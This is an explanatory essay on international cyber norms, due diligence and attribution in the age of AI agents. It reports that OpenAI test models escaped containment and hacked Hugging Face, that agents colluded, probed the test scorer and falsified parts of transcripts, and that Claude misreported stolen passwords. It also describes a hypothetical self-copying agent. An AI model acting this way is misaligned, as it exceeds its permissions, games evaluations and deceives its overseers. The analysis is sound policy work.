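Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, agreed on the eleven norms in June 2015. In shortened form, states should:

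1. Cooperate to make information technology more stable and secure.
2. Consider all the relevant information when an incident occurs, including how hard it is to identify the culprit.
3. Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts.
4. Help each other prosecute criminal and terrorist uses of the technology.
5. Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression.
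6. Not damage critical infrastructure intentionally, or impair its services to the public, in breach of international law.
7. Protect their own critical infrastructure.
8. Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack.
9. Protect the supply chain, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions.
10. Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies.
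11. Not attack another state's emergency response teams, or use their own teams to attack others.

Of the eleven norms, only those on infrastructure and response teams directly limit a government's own attacks. None forbids ordinary espionage, which probably helps explain why governments that spy on one another could all accept them. Many of the other norms require money and skilled staff, and the experts acknowledged that developing countries might not be able to carry them out right away.

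The General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the 2015 report. The next group of experts failed to produce a report in 2017, but in 2021 both the open working group and a new group of 25 experts reaffirmed the norms. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) added several paragraphs of guidance on each norm. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* considers this agreement exceptional because members of the group had been targets of frequent and severe cyber operations.

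### The Global Mechanism

For two decades the UN dealt with state behavior in cyberspace through temporary groups. On July 11, 2025, a working group finished four years of talks by agreeing to create the first permanent UN body on the subject (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). In its final report, the group recalled that governments had agreed to be guided by the earlier reports, so the eleven norms carried over (UN OEWG, 2025). The General Assembly then endorsed the new body, called the Global Mechanism, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It will hold a plenary every year and a review conference every five years (Digital Watch, *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*).

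The Global Mechanism held its first plenary in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026, chaired by Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador. Speakers described AI as a way to find vulnerabilities faster, write more convincing phishing messages and let less skilled attackers do more, according to a summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. There was also a request not to duplicate the UN's separate talks on AI. A thematic group led by Australia and Egypt will look at how new technology threatens critical infrastructure, and the thematic meetings are due to run from December 7 to 11.

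The mechanism has some of the same problems as the groups before it. Russia still wants legally binding agreements and emphasized them in July, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society group, warned that the consensus rule could slow progress and reduce ambition if consensus came to mean unanimity. Governments have also objected to the accreditation of several outside organizations. Supporters say these objections keep the talks from becoming politicized, but the objections may also exclude people who understand the technology, which would be a particular handicap in discussing AI.

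### Attacks on critical infrastructure

Under the infrastructure norm, each government decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. The 2021 United Nations report gives examples ranging from hospitals and power stations to schools and elections, and states that naming them does not condone attacks on anything else.

The norm applies only to attacks that also breach a state's obligations under international law. In a war, a strike on a power station that supplies an army can be lawful, whether the attacker uses a bomb or a computer. The norm therefore adds few prohibitions, but it draws attention to the attacks that governments most want to prevent.

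A larger gap is that the norm, read literally, does not cover breaking into infrastructure without disrupting it. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes that hackers from Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, another Chinese-backed group, had already compromised critical infrastructure. A group that breaks into a water utility and waits would violate the norm only once it caused damage or interrupted the water supply, when it is too late for restraint to help the utility's customers.

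Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2015, the United States and China discussed a stricter commitment not to be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure with cyberweapons in peacetime. Roll Call's *U.S., China Negotiating Cyber Arms Agreement* (2015), quoting the New York Times, reported that such a deal could cover banks, hospitals and phone networks, but not the theft of trade secrets or personal data. The agreement the two presidents announced during the visit was mainly about commercial theft.

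### Due diligence

Due diligence is the expectation that a state will not knowingly let its territory be used for wrongful cyber acts. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) explains that this UN norm comes from an older principle of international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, traces that principle to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality and the protection of foreigners.

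The best-known case is Corfu Channel, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949 after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the court held it responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Governments disagree about whether a similar legal duty binds them in cyberspace, but they have accepted one as a voluntary norm.

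Under the 2021 guidance, the process runs roughly like this:

1. A state learns of a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory, either by itself or because the victim's government notifies it in good faith.
2. It acknowledges the notice, which does not mean that it agrees with what the notice alleges.
3. It makes every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act took place.
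4. It takes reasonable steps within its capacity to end the activity. If it can't do this alone, it may ask other states or private companies for help.

The guidance doesn't expect states to monitor everything on their networks. A state also isn't responsible for an attack just because it came from the state's territory or because the state was notified of it. These limits are sensible, since hackers routinely work through computers in countries they have no connection to. But a government that shelters a ransomware gang can also use them as a good excuse. It can acknowledge a complaint, promise to investigate and report that it found nothing, and the victim may have trouble proving that the government didn't try.

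### Reporting vulnerabilities

Under the vulnerability norm, governments should encourage responsible reporting, but the norm does not commit them to disclose flaws their own spies have found. The United States can decide through its equities process to keep a zero-day secret and still support a researcher who reports a different one. The norm on supply chains goes somewhat further. The 2021 guidance suggests that governments consider measures to prohibit harmful hidden functions and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that could compromise critical infrastructure.

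AI makes cooperation on reporting software flaws more useful, because one company's model can find them in products from dozens of countries. If an American model finds a flaw in a Korean router, the Korean manufacturer is the one that can fix it. The norm also calls for sharing remedies, which may not exist for a misaligned model.

### Whether the norms changed anything

The norms' clearest achievements are diplomatic. Every UN member now has an agreed list of what responsible behavior includes, and governments have set up a directory of contacts for use in an incident. Evidence that the norms have reduced attacks is much harder to find.

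The Ukrainian power grid attack came in December 2015, about five months after the UN published the norms. Western governments blame it on Russia, which had an expert in the group that wrote the norms. NotPetya, also widely attributed to Russia, followed in 2017. Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon recall in *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, that it was aimed at Ukraine but caused billions of dollars in losses around the world and paralyzed companies in Russia too. Both attacks look like clear violations of the infrastructure norm. The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service raised the question of due diligence, because criminals carried it out from abroad.

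Defenders of the norms reasonably reply that people also break laws against burglary, and nobody concludes that those laws are useless. A norm lets other governments say exactly what a state did wrong, and it makes joint sanctions easier to justify. Governments may also have decided against some attacks because of the likely reaction, and outsiders would never hear about those.

The comparison with burglary is limited because states that break the norms face mostly disapproval from other states rather than the police. Nye thought that the risk of damage to its reputation could deter a state, but a government already under heavy sanctions has less reputation to lose. A defender of the norms could also argue that states usually deny such attacks, which suggests they feel some pressure to appear to comply. This is weak evidence, because states also deny espionage, which none of the eleven norms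 forbids. Some critics of persistent engagement add that constant American operations weaken the norms further.

The norms have probably done more to define misconduct than to prevent it. They are still worth having, given how little effort they take, but they are a poor reason to assume that a similar list for AI would stop a determined government.

### Cyber policy as a blueprint for AI

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025), subtitled "Cyber Policy as A Governance Blueprint", argues for modelling AI governance on cyber policy. The Paris Call community prepared it for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The Paris Call is a French-led initiative that lets governments, companies and civil society groups endorse principles for security in cyberspace. Contributors to the report included CSET, the Institute for Security and Technology, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Interpol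 and UNIDIR.

The report draws on two decades of cyber policy to discuss how the world might govern the adversarial use of AI, especially in hacking. Cyber policy suits that subject because breaking into a hospital is still an attack when the adversary uses AI. It was not designed for AI systems that cause harm nobody intended. The Paris Call's membership model may be easier to adopt than the UN's, since AI companies can endorse the Call's principles themselves.

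### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are steps that make governments less likely to misread one another, without forbidding anything. The 2015 United Nations report recommends naming people to call in an emergency, holding regular consultations, sharing national policies and classifying incidents by severity. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* describes a European call in July 2026 to put the existing measures into practice early.

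The first two have now reached AI. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to strengthen crisis communications between their militaries. The American statement referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). This difference is harmless, but the two governments will need to agree on what counts as an incident.

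Expectations before the summit were low. TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* describes a US proposal that AI labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information to help stop AI-linked cyberattacks from spreading. Six days before the Nikkei story, the US had asked the G20 not to write AI rules. But China's cyberspace regulator had recently warned about extreme risks of losing control of AI, so both sides had some reason to want a channel for discussing AI.

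An incident channel suits loss of control better than most ideas borrowed from cyber policy do, because a government can use it to tell another government that it didn't intend an AI agent's hacking. But to be believed, it might have to share the agent's logs or explain how the agent works, and it would be reluctant to reveal either to a rival.

### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though China and Russia had not. Like the UN norms, the declaration isn't legally binding, but it directly addresses systems that behave in unintended ways, which the UN norms don't. Governments that endorse it agree to safeguards such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

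In a narrower statement in November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. It is also unclear whether shutting down a power grid with malicious code would count as a major strike.

Dubber and Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that debates about military AI focus on physical weapons and so have largely ignored cyber agents. A cyber agent can copy itself to many computers, which makes it much harder to contain than a drone, which is in one place. They favor counter-proliferation, AI defenses and non-digital backups, which would still help if an agreement failed.

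### A ban on autonomous attacks

Rosen and Kraprayoon's article calls for new norms as well as better defenses, according to *In Foreign Affairs*, a summary by their institute, IAPS. The article's most specific proposal is a US-China agreement to ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure. A summary by the translation service Lara Translate also mentions rules for reporting major incidents and shared tools for managing crises.

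Self-interest is the best argument for the ban. NotPetya spread back into Russia and damaged companies there, even though it could not plan. A more capable agent might spread further, and its operators might not be able to call it back. Neither country would want to rely on its own agent to recognize which power stations to leave alone.

Compliance with the ban would be difficult to verify. After a blackout, investigators might find the code that caused it but would have trouble telling whether a person had approved the final step. A government could also have an officer approve a list of 500 targets, leave the agent to do the rest, and then claim that a human had been in charge. The ban would need to define how much human control is enough, and perhaps require each side to keep records it could show after an incident.

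Banning autonomous attacks could also appear to permit attacks that are not autonomous. The 2021 UN experts dealt with a similar problem by stating that, in giving examples of critical infrastructure, they did not condone attacks on anything they had left out. A US–China agreement could include a similar sentence.

Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on Europe, propose similar limits. They want the European Union to press for red lines against autonomous operations that target civilian infrastructure, hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons. At a minimum, they would require political approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk deployments. This requirement might be easier to check than a ban, at least within a government, because an inspector could ask for the signature and the assessment. They also think that red lines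 will work only if backed by credible deterrence, and that Europe currently lacks the capability to provide it.

### When a test breaks into a foreign firm

Suppose an American company tests a new model's hacking ability. The engineers believe the test network is cut off from the internet, but someone has left a connection open. The model breaks into a Brazilian payments firm, partly through a rented server in Ireland, and copies its customer records. Something broadly similar happened in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

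On Friday night the US government does not know about the break-in, and it has not violated the due diligence norm, because it does not have to monitor every computer in the country. Even if officials knew that tests like this sometimes went wrong, they knew of a risk and not of an actual intrusion. A stricter rule could require governments to prevent foreseeable accidents, but the UN norm does not.

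On Monday the company reads its logs and realizes what happened, but the government does not automatically find out. If American law requires the company to report the incident, officials may learn of it that afternoon. If not, they can remain unaware while the company's lawyers decide what to do. A government that wants to avoid obligations under the norm therefore has a reason not to require reports, which is the opposite of what the norm is meant to encourage.

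On Wednesday Brazil sends the United States the addresses the attack came from. The United States should acknowledge the notice and help find out what happened. This would mean making sure the company has stopped the test, preserving the logs, checking whether the model left copies of itself anywhere, and telling Brazil which records the model took. Ireland should also help once it hears about the server. Neither country would be admitting responsibility by helping.

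A lawyer for the company could still object that the norm doesn't apply. It covers "internationally wrongful acts", which in law are normally acts of states, and no state ordered this one. The UN guidance does mention non-state actors, so Brazil could argue for a broader reading. Brazil could also rely on the norm about helping states whose critical infrastructure is under attack, since financial services may qualify, but that norm refers to malicious activity and the engineers had no malice. A norm that covers harmful activity regardless of intent would be better for AI.

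Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, argue that cyber norms, including due diligence, presume human intent. In their example, an AI defending an electrical substation blocks suspicious traffic within milliseconds and disrupts a network in a neighboring country before anyone knows. They are right that nobody chose that disruption. But due diligence depends mainly on what the host government knew and then did, and it could apply equally to an accident if the wording changed. The greater difficulty is time, since the event may be over before the neighboring country has worked out whom to contact.

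### Europe's rules and the missing reports

Due diligence works only if governments can find out what AI systems on their territory are doing. Csernatoni and Pawlak think European law is badly suited to this. The EU certifies products before they go on sale, but an agent may pass its assessment and then behave differently after someone connects it to new tools. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, which may include some of the most dangerous cyber agents.

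They want organizations that use agents to log what the agents do, report autonomous failures and be able to suspend an agent whose behavior changes. They also point to the services an agent needs to operate at scale, such as cloud computing, hosting and payments. A government that cannot shut down an agent directly might be able to cut off its server. These proposals are about European regulation but would also give a government the information and the means to respond when another country complained.

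Europe's heavy dependence on American models is a further problem. In mid-2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect disabled them for every customer. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Europe can't rely on an American company's safeguards when Washington can change the terms.

### Companies that hold the capability

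One objection to norms for AI is that they address the wrong party. States built Stuxnet, but private companies train the most capable AI models, and private firms run most of the power grids that AI might defend. Yazdinejad and colleagues apply the point about power grids to the UN norms, which focus on conduct attributable to states.

For the leading companies, the objection seems weaker than it first appears. Due diligence has always covered what private people do on a state's territory, and the directive to Anthropic shows how much power a government has over a company within its borders. The UN norms could therefore reach such companies through national law. But a government might lack the expertise to know what to require, and it may not want to burden companies it regards as a national advantage.

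The objection is much stronger for models that anyone can download. If a group in one country modifies a model from a second and runs it on hacked computers in twenty others, each host government may be able to remove a few copies, but none can stop the whole operation. A norm against publishing the most dangerous models would have to take effect before such an operation began. Governments would also have to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish, and governments that depend on downloadable models would have good reason to resist.

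### Agents that cannot choose to comply

Norms also depend on actors that can decide to follow them. The summary of Rosen and Kraprayoon's article includes the caveat that criminals may not care about a US–China agreement. A misaligned agent would not be a party to one either. A developer can train a model not to attack hospitals, but Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that attackers have repeatedly used prompts to get around models' safety training. Whether an agent would follow such a rule when it conflicted with the agent's own objectives is an alignment question that diplomats can't settle.

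The usual view is that norms would bind the people who build and deploy an AI agent. This works well before deployment, because a government can promise not to release an agent it has no way of shutting down, just as it can promise not to attack a hospital. Once an agent is beyond anyone's control, its government can no longer keep a promise about what the agent will do, but it can still warn other countries, share what it knows about the agent and help remove copies.

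Those duties are the ones most worth agreeing on in advance, because a government that had lost control of an agent would be tempted to say nothing. Admitting it would be embarrassing, and other countries might demand compensation. The UN guidance makes it easier for a state to answer a complaint because it treats acknowledging the complaint as separate from accepting responsibility. An AI norm could similarly protect a government that promptly reported its own accident, although a country whose hospitals had just lost power might not honor it.

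## Attribution and responsibility

Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyber operation and who is responsible for it. A government has to do this before it can complain that another state has broken a norm. The two may be different parties, as when a criminal hacks a bank on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. AI adds cases in which software breaks into a network that neither its developer nor its user asked it to attack.

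### Attribution by degrees

The best-known analysis comes from Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, who were both at King's College London at the time, some years before Buchanan joined CSET and the White House. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, objected to treating attribution as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. They described it as a way of reducing uncertainty about different kinds of questions:

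1. Tactical questions are about how the intruder got in and what the code did.
2. Operational questions are about what kind of operation it was, including its overall design and the attacker's profile.
3. Strategic questions are about who was responsible, why they did it, and how the victim should respond.

When a foreign ministry finds malicious code on its network, an analyst can establish from the code which files it looked for. One operation exposed in 2014 used the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests spies rather than thieves. But the search terms don't show which government sent the spies or what it planned to do with the documents. Uncertainty usually grows as investigators move from the technical evidence to the politics, so a team can be sure how an attack worked and still be guessing about who ordered it.

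Other intelligence can help with the harder questions. After hackers broke into the Pentagon, NASA and several universities in the late 1990s, in a campaign called Moonlight Maze, American investigators combined the forensic evidence with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. The combined evidence allowed them to attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

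The last step in attribution is telling other people the findings. Rid and Buchanan wanted governments and companies to use words such as "likely", as intelligence analysts do, so that readers could see how much of a finding is judgment. They also favored publishing details. In a 2012 speech, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described the Shamoon attack and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without offering evidence of a connection. The press took this as an accusation. When the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, it named six victims and described what the officers had stolen, which made its case more credible. Publishing details can expose an intelligence source, but it also lets outsiders check the analysis and protect their own networks.

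### Why attribution stopped looking impossible

Early pessimism about attribution, expressed in William Lynn's remark that a virus has no return address, was mostly about the difficulty of tracing connections across the internet. Hackers can route an attack through computers in several countries, and some specialists thought that only a redesign of the internet would solve the problem.

But hackers have habits, and a single mistake can expose one who has avoided all the others. The indicted Chinese officers' control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends, Shanghai time. Researchers linked Stuxnet to a later spying program, Duqu, because the two shared code that few people could have had. An investigator at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online alias "cpyy" to a man's photo album, and the pictures in it to a Chinese army building in Shanghai.

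Security companies also found that they could make money from attribution. Mandiant published a report on the same Chinese military unit 15 months before the indictment and gave more forensic detail. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, observes that states have become better at attribution, often with help from such companies, and that investigators have attributed much of the significant cyber activity.

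This record probably makes attribution look easier than it is. Rid and Buchanan acknowledged that the most convincing public evidence usually came from a hacker's mistake, and nobody can count the operations that victims never noticed. Good attribution also takes time and scarce skills, and leaders in a political crisis may have to act before it is complete.

### Identification, blame and legal responsibility

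Technical identification links an operation to particular machines, accounts or people. Political blame is a government's decision to accuse someone, and it depends partly on what the accusation would achieve. A government may be certain that a rival hacked it but say nothing, to protect a source or because the two countries are about to sign a trade agreement.

The legal responsibility of states is narrower. Under the general rules of international law, a state is legally responsible for what its own agencies do, and for what private people do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct. Suppose investigators trace a ransomware attack to a gang whose leader is friendly with local intelligence officers. Other governments might reasonably blame the state for sheltering him, and the state may have ignored the due diligence norm, but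 the friendship alone would not make it legally responsible for the attack.

The White House's August 2026 memorandum on private hacking uses a different test. It exempts only groups known to belong to a government or to work wholly under a government's direction. An American company could therefore legitimately target a gang that usually works for itself but carried out one operation on a government's orders, even though that government was legally responsible for the operation.

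### The campaign Anthropic reported

AI changes the evidence available for all these judgments. Anthropic discovered the Claude Code espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, two months before reporting it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the operators succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic mapped the campaign over ten days, banned the accounts it found, and notified victims and authorities.

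Anthropic's estimate that agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work referred to tactical tasks. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People chose the targets, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take.

The percentage measures who did the work, which is a poor guide to who was responsible. Someone who spends ten minutes approving a break-in is responsible for it, however long the software spent preparing. The campaign was a fairly ordinary kind of misuse, in which agents did the job their operators gave them, though not very reliably. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

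The human share may also have been larger than estimated. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the software that directed Claude was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the same campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

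Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for suspecting the Chinese state. The operators' servers and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and China's Ministry of State Security would probably be interested in the targets. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

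This is much the same kind of evidence that investigators used before AI, and most of it concerns the people rather than the agents. A victim would have found it harder to get, because the agents relied mainly on freely available security-testing tools and there was little distinctive code of the kind that connected Stuxnet and Duqu. Agents can also work through the night, but the operators' office hours were visible in Anthropic's usage logs because people had to log in and give instructions.

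Agents could even imitate another group's habits. In a summary published in Note's *Can AI-generated adversaries break TTP-based attribution?* (2026), researchers describe setting up AI agents to copy five known hacking groups, including APT28, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, and North Korea's Lazarus. On simulated networks, the agents copied the groups closely enough to make attribution from behavior alone significantly harder. A state could use such agents to frame a rival, but faking an intercepted phone call between the rival's officials would be harder. Governments with good intelligence services should therefore be harder to fool than a company that has only its own logs.

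### Doubts about the China attribution

Anthropic's report called the group Chinese state-sponsored without qualification. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hackers' methods, describes it more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". The cautious wording seems better, at least for readers who cannot see the evidence.

Anthropic also left out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that let others search their own networks for the same intruder. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them, organizations couldn't tell whether they too had been victims. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partners. This helped the partners but didn't let the public test the attribution.

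Tiffany Saadé, a Cisco researcher, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could use their own with less risk of being caught. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice, as a message to Washington. They may also simply have wanted the best tool available. The published evidence is weakest on motive, as Rid and Buchanan would have predicted, and can't settle the question.

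### AI companies as attributors

Each victim could see only what happened on its own network, while Anthropic could see the same operators attacking about 30 organizations and read what they asked Claude to do. Anthropic still had to interpret this evidence, because the operators had falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses.

Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) argues that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it took place on the company's own platform. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no company would have had logs to read. Attackers can also divide a campaign among several companies' models so that no single company sees enough to recognize it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) propose an international exchange where model developers and cloud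 providers would combine their evidence.

Attribution has become a regular part of Anthropic's work. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a "Russian-aligned" espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. These descriptions are usefully limited, because a group can be aligned with Russia without taking orders from its government, and Chinese students aren't necessarily agents of the Chinese state.

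Anthropic's researchers also found gaps in MITRE's catalog, a common vocabulary for describing attacks. They matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to its categories, but it had no entries for an AI system directing a whole attack or deciding for itself what to do next. An analyst could record that an intruder had stolen a password and moved to another machine, but would have no standard way to record whether a person or an AI agent had decided to do so, which matters for assigning responsibility.

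Security companies such as Mandiant also had a commercial interest in attribution, since a famous report attracts customers. An AI company has the further problem that its own product was used in the attack, so it may want to show that it is vigilant while saying less about why its safeguards failed. Letting outside investigators see the logs would be a better check than asking readers to trust the company, especially when the company accuses a government.

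### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a site where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 its staff discovered that someone had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company's AI tools had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, but the company did not know which model had powered the agents or who was running them. It reported the case to law enforcement.

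The tactical evidence was therefore good, but the strategic questions had no answer. Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" who had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a downloadable model without restrictions. This was a reasonable guess, but the company was assuming that somebody had wanted to break in.

The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate suspicious activity on their own systems. The following day, according to OpenAI, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the company's agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

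On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to carry out. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards, and they were not supposed to have direct internet access.

The two companies solved the case by comparing evidence, and either would have struggled to solve it alone. The server name might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but investigators could just as easily have concluded that hackers had taken over an OpenAI server. The first break-in was on July 11, and the companies did not match their evidence until July 20. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If the victim had been a defense ministry during a border crisis, officials might have blamed the enemy long before anyone at an AI company checked the right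 files.

### How OpenAI and outsiders explained it

After identifying its models, OpenAI first said that they were fixated on finding solutions to the test. Five weeks later, in August, the attribution to OpenAI was unchanged, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a somewhat different conclusion about the models' behavior with help from a Redwood Research researcher. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

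OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also acknowledged missed warnings. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents communicating with each other and getting onto the internet. After another alert on June 27, staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the affected system offline in early July, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. It said the leaders handling the response had not understood how significant the communication between agents was.

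The outside inquiry was valuable but not fully independent. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI controlled their access and could remove nonpublic information from their report. METR said it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

### Who answers in law

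The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows both criminal charges and civil lawsuits. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would be committing a crime, but that the law is harder to apply when an AI agent does it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the company behind the agent could be liable. The main obstacle, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, is that the statute requires intent and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

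Ryan Calo, who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He thinks a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, meaning that the company went ahead despite being substantially certain the crime would occur. But now that such incidents have begun to happen, he expects it to become easier to show that a company could have anticipated one. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during tests.

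OpenAI's June alert would be an obvious place for a lawyer to start, since it came before the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear that the alert shows anything close to recklessness, because the staff who saw it may not have expected agents to attack another company. The courts may not have to decide, because according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to sue.

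British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Parliament passed the relevant act in 1990, long before such agents existed. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm online should be an offense. Such an offense would at least focus the court on what the company knew and did, without requiring proof of criminal intent that no one had.

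### An agent whose operator has gone

OpenAI could investigate its own agents and shut them down. Suppose instead that a man in Portugal downloads a model published by a Canadian company and uses it to build an agent that steals passwords from small businesses. He tells it to keep itself running, and it copies itself to hacked office computers in a dozen countries. He dies in March, leaving nobody to sell the passwords, but in June the agent breaks into a clinic in Chile and adds the clinic's passwords to the collection.

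The clinic's investigators can probably establish how the agent got in. They trace the connection to an accountant's computer in Poland, but the accountant is another victim. At this stage they have identified only machines and their owners.

The operation looks like the work of a criminal gang, except that the stolen passwords never appear for sale. Its reaction to publicity might be another clue to whether anyone is in charge. Rid and Buchanan describe how the operators of a spying campaign called Careto dismantled it within an hour of its exposure, and the Chinese unit in Mandiant's report stopped the exposed activity for 41 days. An agent with no operator might carry on as before, but this would not prove that nobody was in charge, since some human hackers also ignore publicity.

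If investigators find the dead man, they will know who launched the agent. He was responsible for starting it and for making it hard to stop, but he had never heard of the Chilean clinic. His desire for money explains why the agent steals passwords, though not why it chose that clinic three months after he died. If he had once sold passwords to an intelligence service, investigators might wrongly conclude that the service was still running the operation.

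Chile could complain to Portugal, Canada or Poland, but none of them directed the attack, so none would be legally responsible on that ground. A government that knew about copies on its territory would still be expected to exercise due diligence. The Canadian company might face questions about publishing the model.

Attribution normally gives a victim someone to arrest, sanction or negotiate with, but here even a correct attribution identifies a man who has died. A list of the infected computers and the people who can clean them would help the clinic more.

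### What identifiers and logs would add

Identifiers are one way to make agents easier to trace. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving agents lasting credentials to present when they deal with critical infrastructure. The operator of a power grid or hospital could verify these credentials cryptographically. If a scheduling agent with such a credential began behaving oddly, the hospital could identify who was responsible for it and ask the issuer to suspend the credential.

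The man in Portugal would have had no reason to register his agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that an attack using an open model on private hardware could be beyond the reach of any model developer or cloud provider. Identifiers might still help the clinic if nearly all legitimate agents carried them, because it could then refuse access to any agent without one. Until then, such a policy would also block useful software. A criminal might also steal a valid identifier and lead investigators to an innocent company.

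If the traffic at Hugging Face had carried an OpenAI identifier, a phone call might have prevented nine days of uncertainty. But the agents had used other companies' services as relays, and the identifier might have been lost along the way.

Logs could provide information that an identifier can't. Just Security's proposals for AI agents in government-approved hacking call for detailed, tamper-proof logs as a basis for accountability. In the Portuguese case, a log might preserve the man's original instructions, his last login in March and the agent's later choice of targets. Investigators could then separate what he had asked for from what the agent did after he was gone.

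Someone other than the agent would have to keep the log. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors see, which suggests a separate record can work. Logs can also be hard to review. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

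### Human decisions and "rogue" AI

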